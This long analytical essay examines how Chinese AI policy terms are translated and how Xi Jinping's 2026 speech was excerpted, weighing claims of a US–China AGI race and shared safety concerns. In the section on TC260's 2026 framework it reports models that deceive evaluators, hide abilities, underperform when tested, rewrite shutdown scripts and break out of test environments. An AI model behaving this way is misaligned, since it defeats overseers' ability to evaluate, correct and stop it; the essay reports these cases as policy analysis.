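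Their 2022 report, based on hundreds of Chinese documents, supports a more modest conclusion. They rejected "AGI" as ambiguous and too closely associated with human minds, and preferred "general AI". They found that Chinese writers used *tongyong rengong zhineng* for a search for more broadly capable AI, which might turn out less capable than people, about equal to them, or better. They even praised the Chinese word order because it doesn't suggest that the goal is to copy human intelligence. The two statements are compatible if "AGI" means only "broadly capable AI", as it does in CSET's sentence about the 2017 plan. However, a congressional aide who reads that China announced an intent to create AGI will probably think of a machine that can do anything a person can. CSET has continued to use both expressions. One sentence in the introduction to its *Wuhan's AI Development* refers to both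 the city's "AGI initiatives" and China's "march to general AI".

Scientists wrote many of the texts that use the two terms interchangeably, so the finding is most useful for interpreting the 2017 phrase, which comes from a list of research topics. It is less useful for the Politburo's sentence, since politicians may have taken the term from news about ChatGPT. Even for the 2017 phrase, the finding does not show whether *tongyong* describes the AI or the mathematical models.

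Evidence that does not depend on translation also shows that people in China, some of them with state money, are trying to build AGI in the American sense. When Alibaba's chief executive announced in 2025 that the company was aiming for AGI and then superintelligence, he defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries, works on agents with core human cognitive abilities. CSET's study of papers from 2018 to 2022 found that most were about routine applications but that "a significant body" dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. This evidence does not show whether the national government has adopted the goal of building AGI.

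### A commission's call for a Manhattan Project

The claim that China is racing had its greatest effect in Washington in November 2024. That month, the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation in its annual report was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who later became an under secretary of state, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

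The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report and found nothing to support Helberg's statement, as he wrote the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommended an American programme. Reuters had printed Helberg's statement without challenge in a story of about 300 words, which far more people would read. Lovely also criticised the commission's definition, under which AGI is "as good as or better than" people and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different levels of ability, and the people running a programme would need to know which one to aim for.

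Lovely claimed only that the commission should have included solid evidence in the report if it had any, not that China wasn't racing. The commission could have cited the Politburo's sentence, the Beijing measures or CSET's research. Accurately translated, these would have shown that Chinese leaders were promoting more general AI and that some state-backed researchers wanted the human-level kind. They would not have shown a race, which also requires urgency and a large commitment of resources. The commission could defend its recommendation without Helberg's claim by arguing that AGI would be so powerful that the United States should get it first whether or not China is trying. That argument depends on forecasts about technology. It also weakens the case for a wartime programme, because a country with no close rival has more time to be careful.

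The most direct reply to Helberg's claim came in September 2025 from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. They wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They said that most of the influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step but probably not enough, that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that it was unclear whether the leaders wanted it. They also said that the government was concentrating on spreading AI through the economy, with no sign of investment on the scale of a Manhattan Project. Liu's Transformer article reaches similar conclusions, but it draws on a paper that Liu and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with others, so it isn't independent support. Liu also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls a race for decisive strategic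 advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true if enough people act on it.

ChinaTalk also judged that its Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. The Believer's best evidence was a February 2025 People's Daily article and a Bank of China promise made shortly before it. In the article, Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". The bank had promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan over five years. The Skeptic answered that this was about $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, while the American Stargate project intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing for AGI. ChinaTalk found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, but warned that its conclusion described early 2025 and might not last.

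Advocates of cooperation can overstate the linguistic argument too. Liu writes that *tongyong rengong zhineng* "more directly translates" as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and is less loaded than the English term. That translation is correct word for word, but a technical term's meaning depends on how people use it, and many Chinese researchers use this one to mean AGI. The case against a race is stronger when it relies on budgets and priorities rather than translation.

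### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities up to 2030, contains the sentence 鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新,探索通用人工智能发展路径. The first half encourages work on AI that handles several kinds of data, AI agents, robots and swarm intelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, translates the second half as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". A post on the online forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, translates it as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Qian's version presents AGI as a goal to be reached, while the LessWrong version leaves open whether the technology already exists and needs a direction.

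The author of the LessWrong post called the sentence "concerning". A commenter replied that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and cited an essay that denied the 2017 plan had "a goal of building AGI" and argued that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation. The post's author accepted that this "certainly changes things", but later objected that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan. The author argued that goals in a five-year plan usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders, so the new sentence would commit resources in a way that the old one did not. The commenter agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and advised against relying on machine translation alone.

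The essay's argument is persuasive for 2017, but it doesn't show what the drafters meant nine years later. Qian accepts the general-purpose reading of the 2017 plan but thinks that reading is no longer safe. The evidence is in the next sentence of the Five-Year Plan, where the drafters call for general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*) and industry-specific models to advance in parallel. If *tongyong rengong zhineng* meant only general-purpose models, the drafters would have listed the same thing twice and told researchers to explore a path to products that Chinese companies were already selling. "AGI" is the more likely meaning here, though "development paths" could still refer to ways of building up an industry.

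The sentence also resembles the city of Beijing's 2023 call to explore new paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. By 2026, the wording had moved from a municipal document to the country's main planning document. Qian traces the other technologies in the sentence to Chinese scientists who had been presenting them as routes to AGI. One of these scientists, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at a study session on AI in April 2025. Zheng believes AGI must sense, act in and adjust to its physical and social surroundings, as well as process data.

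That study session shows the risk of reading too much into a briefing. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the state media summary, introduces Xi's speech as a call for superiority in AI, better domestic chips and software, and attention to risks. Chan noted that Xi did not mention AGI, yet the Jamestown author described the speech as a "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon".

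Liu reads the cautious verb "explore" as a sign that Beijing has not committed itself to any approach. The LessWrong post points out that the subject gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. According to Qian, the executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and will change everything.

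### What the evidence supports in 2026

In November 2024, the published texts supported the claim that China's leaders wanted more general AI, in a sense that included both chatbots and more human-like systems. By the spring of 2026, they supported the stronger claim that the national government had probably made exploring AGI one of its many research aims. Neither set of texts supports Helberg's statement that China is racing towards AGI.

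The government's conduct supports the same conclusion. Chan proposed three signs of a sprint and found none of them in February 2026. The first was importing as many of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips as possible, but Beijing was limiting imports to protect Chinese chip-makers. The second was taking over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and putting the computing power in one place. The third was stopping companies from giving away their best models, but Beijing was encouraging these releases. The Five-Year Plan does include a national network for pooling computing power, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explained in a DigiChina forum that the plan's aim was to get more out of the hardware China already had.

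Chan's signs would reveal an American kind of race, won by whoever trains the largest model in secret. Many of the Chinese scientists Qian quotes expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. A government that agreed with them might spend its money on robots and factories, and its AGI programme would be hard to distinguish from industrial policy. Qian also found Chinese laboratories taking what Americans would call early steps towards self-improving AI, without using that term. Counting how often *tongyong rengong zhineng* appears in official documents would miss this work. In September 2025 a state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

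Official Chinese statements on AGI also tend to be more cautious than the American debate, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. A secretive government could publish much the same documents as a cautious one, so the texts cannot rule out a hidden programme. That uncertainty may justify watching Chinese laboratories closely, but an analyst who relies on it should say that the concern is about what China might be hiding. The sentence in the Five-Year Plan is better evidence of an AGI programme than the 2017 plan, which is poor evidence in any translation. "AGI" is a fair translation of the term in that sentence as long as the writer keeps the word "explore".

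## How terms are translated for the cooperation reading: anquan and kekong

The cooperation reading relies on a doubtful translation of its own. Its usual evidence is that Chinese officials, companies and scientists talk about "AI safety". The Chinese word is *anquan*, which even Chinese drafters translate sometimes as "safety" and sometimes as "security". National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, publishes an "AI Safety Governance Framework". It also oversaw a national standard for chatbots and similar services, which the drafters titled in English "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". Both Chinese titles contain *anquan*.

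CSET's translators rendered *anquan* as "safety" in most of the Standardization Administration of China's standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). They explained in a note that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. That is reasonable, but a reader who knows AI safety from English sources would not guess the first item on the standard's list of safety risks: "Incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system." A chatbot's operator would see producing such text by mistake as an accident, but not many Western safety researchers study accidents of this kind. Jeffrey Ding writes "safety/security" in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, which is clumsy but keeps both meanings visible.

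### The December 2024 pledge

The seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 pledge proposed a system for testing AI models during development, including red-teaming, in which testers ask a model questions to see whether its answers are safe. According to the China Media Project, Scott Singer saw a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on the need for safeguards against "catastrophic AI risks". Jack Clark's sentence about China's concern for "the same safety risks" makes a broader claim, about a country instead of a group of companies. It could mean either that people in China also worry about the dangers Anthropic worries about, or that the two lists of dangers are identical.

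Alex Colville objects that the companies' own rule-making shows what they meant by "safety and security". Chinese regulators had been preparing standards for generative AI since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about them when they signed. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Matt Sheehan. A company can't legally launch a model in China without filing it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and meeting its standards. Colville concludes that the signatories probably understood AI safety as "a Party-led initiative that puts political security first".

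Colville wrote that the CAC released the standards in March 2025, but the published text of the main standard is dated 25 April and lists two other agencies as issuers. The difference hardly affects the argument, because TC260, which administers the standard, is under the CAC.

### What the 2025 standard covers

In an appendix, the Standardization Administration of China lists 31 "main safety risks" in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values". Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance. Nothing on the list concerns a model that deceives its developers, resists being switched off or helps someone build a biological weapon.

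Colville reported that the standard requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The bank is in a second appendix, also marked "for Reference". However, the main text requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled output be free of all 31 risks, and it refers companies to that appendix for the test method.

To see what the questions might look like, Colville examined samples that one of the main drafting bodies had helped create and a company had marketed as a supplement to the standard. Some test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Others treat Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity", or academic research and public art as possible forms of terrorism or extremism.

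Politics looks less dominant in the standard's minimum question counts than in the order of its list. A company needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others, so socialist core values account for at least 400 of the 2,000 questions and discrimination for 450. The eight "core values" risks also include violence, pornography and ethnic hatred, which American companies filter too. Three of the eight are plainly about protecting the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. Officials can stretch others, such as "false and harmful information", to cover dissent. Colville wrote that these weren't the usual questions about subjects such as suicide or radicalisation, but both fit on the list, under harm to health and promotion of extremism.

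Other parts of the standard support Colville more strongly. Companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, with at least 200 for each core-values risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination and no minimum for anything else. They must also prepare two sets of at least 500 questions to test when a model refuses to answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first set, which covers core values and discrimination. It may refuse no more than 5% of the second set, which includes questions on China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. A chatbot therefore can't pass by avoiding politics and has to discuss China's political system in a way the regulator accepts.

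Colville's tests of three chatbots suggest what that means in practice. Colville asked each one, in English, "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs?" GLM-4.5, from the Beijing company Zhipu, and DeepSeek's R1 named no programmes and said that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives, and praised Uyghur culture "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony". When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model replied that there was no such thing.

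### Whether the standard explains the pledge

These results confirm that political censorship is part of what makes a Chinese chatbot *anquan*. They show little about what else the word includes, because Colville reports no questions about weapons, hacking or deception. The new standard had not yet taken effect, but its drafters based it on technical rules that TC260 had published in February 2024, so the companies were already used to similar demands.

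The standard's scope is a bigger problem for the argument. Its drafters explain that it is mainly for services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". It regulates what chatbots tell the public and does not cover what an unreleased model might do in a laboratory. Food hygiene rules are also about *anquan*, but they don't show whether a country worries about nuclear accidents. Someone who takes the standard as the whole meaning of AI *anquan* has chosen one passage from a larger set of documents, the same fault Colville finds in Singer.

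Colville's other link, the companies' part in drafting the standard, can support the opposite conclusion. The standard lists 41 drafting organisations, including universities, phone makers and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei are on the list, but Zhipu, which signed the pledge, is not. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that Alibaba and Huawei also appear in the acknowledgments of the 2025 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers weapons and loss of control. If helping to write a document shows what a company means by *anquan*, then Alibaba uses the word in both the standard's sense and the framework's.

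The pledge may also come from a different part of the government. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has a central role in companies' safety commitments. CAICT's idea of *anquan* is wider than the chatbot standard's. In a recent report, it named "alignment resistance" and AI that develops self-awareness as "frontier risks". The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) also distinguishes AI *anquan* from traditional network and data *anquan*, on the grounds that the risks take more complex forms and are harder to test for.

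CAICT's tests have not kept up with its reports. Ding found that the first version of CAICT's safety benchmark, in April 2024, included topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". The update for the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

So the standard doesn't refute Singer's reading of the pledge, but it does refute Clark's sentence if "the same safety risks" means an identical list. Colville's case is strongest on the rules that companies must satisfy before they can sell anything. Sheehan and Singer agree with Colville there, calling control of politically sensitive content "the core driver" of China's binding AI regulations to date. Three months earlier, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) made a similar point, describing Chinese policy since 2017 as a contest between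 control and growth. Neither Sheehan nor Singer thinks China's AI rules are mainly about catastrophe. They disagree with Colville about how much weight to give the non-binding documents.

### The senses of kekong

*Kekong* ("controllable") has a wider range than *anquan*, but the words around it usually narrow the meaning:

| Phrase | Usual English | Typical use | What someone must be able to control |
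|---|---|---|---|
| 自主可控 *zizhu kekong* | Independent, or indigenous, and controllable | Policy on chips and software | The supply, so that no foreign company can cut it off |
| 安全可控 *anquan kekong* | Safe, or secure, and controllable | Cybersecurity law; a guiding principle of the 2026 framework | Networks and data in the law; AI in general in the framework |
| 安全、可靠、可控 *anquan, kekao, kekong* | Safe, reliable and controllable | The 2017 plan; speeches and diplomacy | The direction in which AI develops |
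| 风险可控 *fengxian kekong* | With controllable risk | Trials of new technology under supervision | The damage if a trial goes wrong |
| 操作可控性 *caozuo kekongxing* | Operational controllability | The 2026 framework, on models that resist shutdown | The model |

Only the last phrase has the meaning that an AI safety researcher would expect from "controllable". The second phrase is the hardest to interpret. In the National Security Law of 2015, *anquan kekong* applies to core information technology, infrastructure and data. Foreign companies feared at the time that officials would treat anything foreign as uncontrollable. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice announcing the new framework, uses the same four characters in a principle about risk awareness and ends with a hope that AI will benefit humanity.

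The three-part phrase is the vaguest and has become a stock phrase. The 2017 plan uses it in the sentence on risk. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) cites a similar line from Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, that AI should become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, ends with China's willingness to work with all parties to steer AI in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" direction. That line is weak evidence that China fears rogue AI, because the phrase was already in the 2017 plan.

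### Did "controllable" mean made in China?

Sceptics also choose between meanings. According to The Economist's *Technological trade-offs* (2026), Xi said in 2017 that AI must always be "controllable", "meaning produced domestically under the authority of the government". The article cites no speech or document, so a reader can't tell which Chinese phrase "controllable" translates.

The explanation is right if the phrase was *zizhu kekong*. Xi used that phrase in December 2017, at a Politburo study session on big data, when he called for independent and controllable supply chains in that industry. That year's main text on AI, the State Council's plan, lists dangers just before "controllable", and dependence on foreign suppliers isn't among them. When Xi applied the three-part phrase to AI at another study session, in October 2018, he linked it to potential risks and national security. He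 used different words for domestic production in a separate passage, where he called for China to keep core AI technology firmly in its own hands (牢牢掌握在自己手里).

"Under the authority of the government" is easier to defend. The 2017 plan provides for official supervision of AI, and a state needs AI to be controllable in order to supervise it. The Economist's explanation therefore fits one phrase well but is about half right for the phrase Chinese leaders normally use about AI.

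### The Third Plenum decision

The sceptics' account does not easily explain a decision the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted in July 2024 at its Third Plenum, a meeting that often sets the direction of economic reform. Among more than 300 reforms, the committee promised to establish a supervision system for AI *anquan* (建立人工智能安全监管制度). Sheehan treated the decision as a sign that the leadership's idea of AI safety was widening to include the large-scale risks being discussed abroad.

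The committee did not define the term, so the argument depends on where the term appears. It is in a passage on public safety that also covers disasters, industrial accidents, food, drugs and biosecurity. The committee dealt with generative AI in the chapter on culture, next to the management of online content and public opinion. AI *anquan* would have belonged in that chapter if it had meant only censorship, so its placement is good evidence that the Party leadership also had something else in mind.

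The evidence doesn't show what that was. The passage on public safety is part of a chapter on national security, and the clause on AI shares a sentence with cybersecurity, so "AI security" is as justifiable a translation as "AI safety". A reader in July 2024 could reasonably have expected rules on hacking, self-driving car accidents or rogue systems.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

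TC260 gave a fuller answer two months later in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which lists about 26 risks. Roughly half concern cyberattacks, data, faulty components or the content that AI produces. One is the misuse of AI for weapons and other dual-use technology. The last is that AI might become uncontrollable in future. It could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people. This is close to what Western researchers mean by loss of control, but it is only one entry, and TC260 presented it as a distant prospect. The committee had already suggested in a 2019 white paper that autonomous algorithms might improve themselves.

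The second version came out in September 2025 and covered nearly thirty risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, TC260 added a five-level risk scale and a third category for AI's wider effects on society, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. Sheehan and Singer found that the new version covered catastrophe in much more detail than the first had. TC260 warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping such material out of training data. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, the committee put human control first and called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations" it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control".

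Loss of control was still a small part of the list, but it had moved up to the opening statement of principles. Wang Yingchun, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily, and thought the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. A Wang Yingchun is also one of the main drafters of the 2025 chatbot standard, whose drafting bodies include a Shanghai AI centre. This is probably the same person, in which case an expert who publicly welcomed rules against uncontrollable AI had also worked on rules against subversive chatbots.

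TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, goes further on the three subjects that matter most to Western safety researchers. On self-improvement, TC260 states in the preface that AI is already showing signs of accelerating itself through recursive improvement (自我递归提升), and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to predict and control it. On deception, TC260 lists the risk that a model may break rules to complete a task, take system privileges without permission, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. In a box beside this entry, TC260 describes reported cases in which some models rewrote or disabled their shutdown scripts, some deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being evaluated, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. On loss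 of control, the framework's fifth principle is that AI must always remain under human control.

Even so, these subjects take up a small part of the risk list. Of the seventeen risks that come from the technology itself, only one is about models that deceive or disobey, and another is partly about inadequate alignment in training. At least four concern attacks or technical flaws, including malicious prompts, poisoned data and insecure hardware and software. Illegal output appears in this group only as a result of attacks or bad training data. TC260 treats escape from human control as one of AI's wider effects on society, a category that fills about two of the eleven pages on risks in the Chinese edition. The risks of using AI fill six pages, beginning with AI agents and robots. Agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves, also have an appendix of about nine pages.

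Counting uses of *shikong* ("loss of control") would exaggerate how much of the text is about AI takeover. In the fifth principle, TC260 applies the word first to the behaviour of AI agents, and later to a single robot that goes wrong in a warehouse or on a production line. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI. The glossary describes two sides of it: a machine stops working according to rules or human wishes, and people lose the ability to manage it. An agent that deletes a user's files fits the first, and an AI that no one can switch off fits both.

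### Which meanings overlap

Chinese AI *anquan* and Western AI safety now clearly overlap in their concern with models that deceive people or resist shutdown, models that provide knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, and AI development that its makers can no longer control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) noted that TC260 acknowledged the risks of weapons misuse and loss of control and wanted "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks, an aim TC260 repeated in 2026. Both terms also cover discrimination and privacy, though many English speakers would call those AI ethics.

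The two English words for *anquan* used to be easiest to separate in cybersecurity, where security meant protection from attackers and safety meant protection from accidents. TC260's 2026 framework describes an agent that, while pursuing a legitimate task, breaks the rules, forms an intention to attack and carries it out. Because such a case is both an accident and an attack, CSET's distinction, which worked well enough for a standard on chatbots, does not help here. An American translator could use either word without misleading anyone.

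*Anquan* includes the political security of the Party and the security of supply, which Western AI safety does not. The chatbot standard puts political security first. Among the risks that come from the technology itself, TC260 lists "individual countries" using export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software and tools. American chip controls are thus an AI *anquan* risk in a document that the committee calls a "safety" framework in English. If American negotiators worked through TC260's list with Chinese counterparts, they would have to discuss those controls.

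Political security and human control can also be hard to separate. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A system that ignored its operators would threaten both, so Chinese and American officials might want the same off-switch for partly different reasons, though they would disagree about a system that obeys its users and tells them about Tiananmen Square.

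The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) gives a more accurate version of Clark's sentence, saying that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for "some of the same risks" that worry researchers at Anthropic. In 2017 this claim would have been hard to support from the national plan. By September 2024 one item in TC260's list fully supported it, and two years later the committee was describing specific behaviours that safety researchers test for. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

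The overlap is still much larger in advisory documents than in the rules companies have to follow. In the 2026 framework, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and nothing in the document is mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use the framework as a benchmark. TC260 set a precedent when it turned parts of the first version into standards on labelling AI-generated content within about a year. But the CAC had a long-standing interest in labelling, which it does not have in deception by models.

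Chinese specialists also have different priorities from Western safety researchers. For *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan asked roughly twelve people who advise the Chinese government and companies, early in 2026, to rank AI risks by how much they worried about them over the next decade. Misinformation and jobs were almost tied at the top, far ahead of everything else. Sheehan calls the survey "very unscientific", and the views of so few advisers can't be taken as the government's.

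The overlap is most likely to appear in binding rules on AI agents. In spring 2026 an agent called OpenClaw became a craze in China and deleted some users' data, and regulators banned it from banks and other sensitive sectors. According to The Economist, the government then asked a group of experts to propose safety standards and rules for how agents behave. The immediate worries were hackers, leaked personal data and agents that take over a device, which all fall under *anquan* in its older sense of cybersecurity. Rules that made agents stay within their permissions and stop when told to would also address part of what Western researchers mean by loss of control.

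## Where a quotation is cut: Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

A writer can pick a representative passage, translate every term well and still mislead by ending the quotation a sentence too early. Xi Jinping's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is a useful example because anyone can compare an excerpt with the full text, which officials published in Chinese and English. Xi was attending the conference for the first time. The previous day, 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai.

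### The four points

Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four recommendations to all countries:

1. Openness: AI is a new engine of growth, and countries should encourage open-source models, share technology and use AI in every industry.
2. Risk: AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". Countries should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent misuse, and keep AI under human control at all times. They should also oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others.
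3. Culture: AI should not wear away the diversity of civilisations, and humanity's common values should shape the values of AI.
4. Governance: the United Nations should have an important role. Countries should coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, agree on a global framework soon, and help poorer countries so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice".

Xi then said that the core industries of China's "smart economy" were already worth over 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan had set that figure for the core AI industry in 2030, although the two categories may not match. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. Near the end he returned to risk and said that measures to prevent *shikong* (loss of control) must keep up with the technology.

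### How MIRI joined its quotation

MIRI put this speech first in its list of promising Chinese statements. The memo quotes Xi in three pieces, in this order:

1. "With AI advancing at a staggering speed, we must" and then, after an ellipsis, "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Both parts are from the closing remarks.
2. "A consensus-based global governance framework", from the point on governance.
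3. A list that starts with "laws and regulations" and ends with "ensure that AI is always under human control", from the point on risk.

MIRI's ellipsis is harmless. It omits a call for AI to benefit humanity and another for precise oversight, and it joins parts of two consecutive English sentences. The Chinese original is a single sentence built on *yue … yue* (越……越), "the more … the more", which says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. The official translators lost part of that connection when they split the sentence, and the ellipsis happens to restore it.

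The new order is more misleading because it puts the "framework" between two passages about control, so a reader will probably assume that Xi was proposing a framework to keep AI under control. In the speech, the framework was to result from coordination on "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", and the next sentence is about helping the Global South. Such a framework might include safety, but Xi did not present it as mainly a safety measure.

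The last excerpt MIRI quotes ends at a full stop, so it looks complete. The next sentence in the same paragraph of the speech is about "overstretching" national security. Xi named no country, but American restrictions on chips and other technology are the obvious target.

One test of whether a cut is fair is whether the omitted neighbouring sentence would change what a reader concludes. The sentence missing from MIRI's quotation makes no difference to a reader who concludes only that Xi has publicly warned about losing control of AI. But MIRI presents its quotations as evidence of a Chinese "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI", and the sentence matters for that purpose because it shows that Xi raised American restrictions under the same heading as human control. An American official who had seen only MIRI's version might be surprised when Chinese negotiators brought up chips in a meeting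 about AI safety.

MIRI could reply that the complaint is not a condition. The sentence begins with *tongshi* (同时), "at the same time", and Xi did not say that China would cooperate on loss of control only if Washington lifted its restrictions. Governments often put a grievance next to an offer, and MIRI's footnote names the full speech so readers can check it. This is a good defence of using the speech as evidence that China is willing to talk. It doesn't justify omitting the complaint, which MIRI could have mentioned in one more clause, and it doesn't answer the objection about the framework.

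### The same speech in the news

The Associated Press made nearly the opposite cut. Its report, published by Fortune as *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan 2026), mentions the "overstretching" complaint in the first sentence, repeats it in a subheading and quotes it in full. It does not mention human control, early warning or loss of control. A reader would conclude that Xi had talked about access to technology and American restrictions. Including the sentence just before the complaint in Xi's speech would have changed that conclusion.

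Another site's headline for the same story, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, adds that Xi "chides US for its curbs on tech sharing". Someone who read only the headline could have taken the speech as conciliatory or as a rebuke, depending on the site.

By the usual standards of news, the line about loss of control that Ng and Chan left out was a better story than the complaint about American restrictions. As far as Rebecca Arcesati knew, it was Xi's first reference to loss of control of AI in particular. Ng and Chan themselves describe the complaint as "longstanding", though they could say that the restrictions were a current dispute and that a short news story can't cover everything.

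Reuters covered both subjects but gave them very different prominence. Its report, published as AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026), starts with China's challenge to American influence over the rules for AI. Human control comes in the eleventh paragraph, even though the reporters call this part of the speech Xi's "clearest remarks to date on AI safety". In the next paragraph, Reuters says Xi warned about "autonomous AI systems that could evade human oversight and control", but Xi spoke of loss of control without giving a cause. Reuters added the autonomous systems, which makes him sound closer to Western safety researchers than his own words do.

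Semafor's short item *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) makes an addition that has the opposite effect. It reports that Xi was "vowing to challenge US dominance of the sector" through open-source models, but the speech contains no such vow. Semafor published the item about three hours after the Reuters report, with a picture supplied through Reuters and some of the same phrases, so the writer probably condensed the Reuters story. If so, the writer turned a reporter's interpretation of the speech into a promise by Xi. Semafor also wrote that Xi had warned that new injustices "were emerging", whereas he had talked about preventing them. The item does not mention safety.

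*China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, shows that a short report can quote the speech more fairly. It quotes both the line on human control and the complaint about national security, but several paragraphs apart, so a reader can't tell that Xi said one straight after the other. A photo caption wrongly says Xi wanted to avoid China suffering "new historical injustices". As the article itself explains, he was referring to countries in the Global South.

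### What the race reading takes from the speech

Writers who emphasise Chinese ambition made less use of Xi's words than of the event itself. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation article, traces how the conference grew from a showcase for domestic policy into a platform for China's international plans. It quotes the speech once, on the promise to "further support global AI development and advance global AI capacity building", and then reports the 5,000 training places. The quotation passes the neighbouring-sentence test because the article includes the details that follow it in the speech.

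Thome's article omits everything Xi said about risk in 2026. It does quote a letter Xi sent to the first conference in 2018, which mentioned "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance and called for countries to explore them together. Readers therefore learn that Xi connected AI with risk eight years ago, but not that his language had become stronger. This is a modest fault in an article about the history of the conference, though it would be a serious one in an article about whether China takes AI risk seriously.

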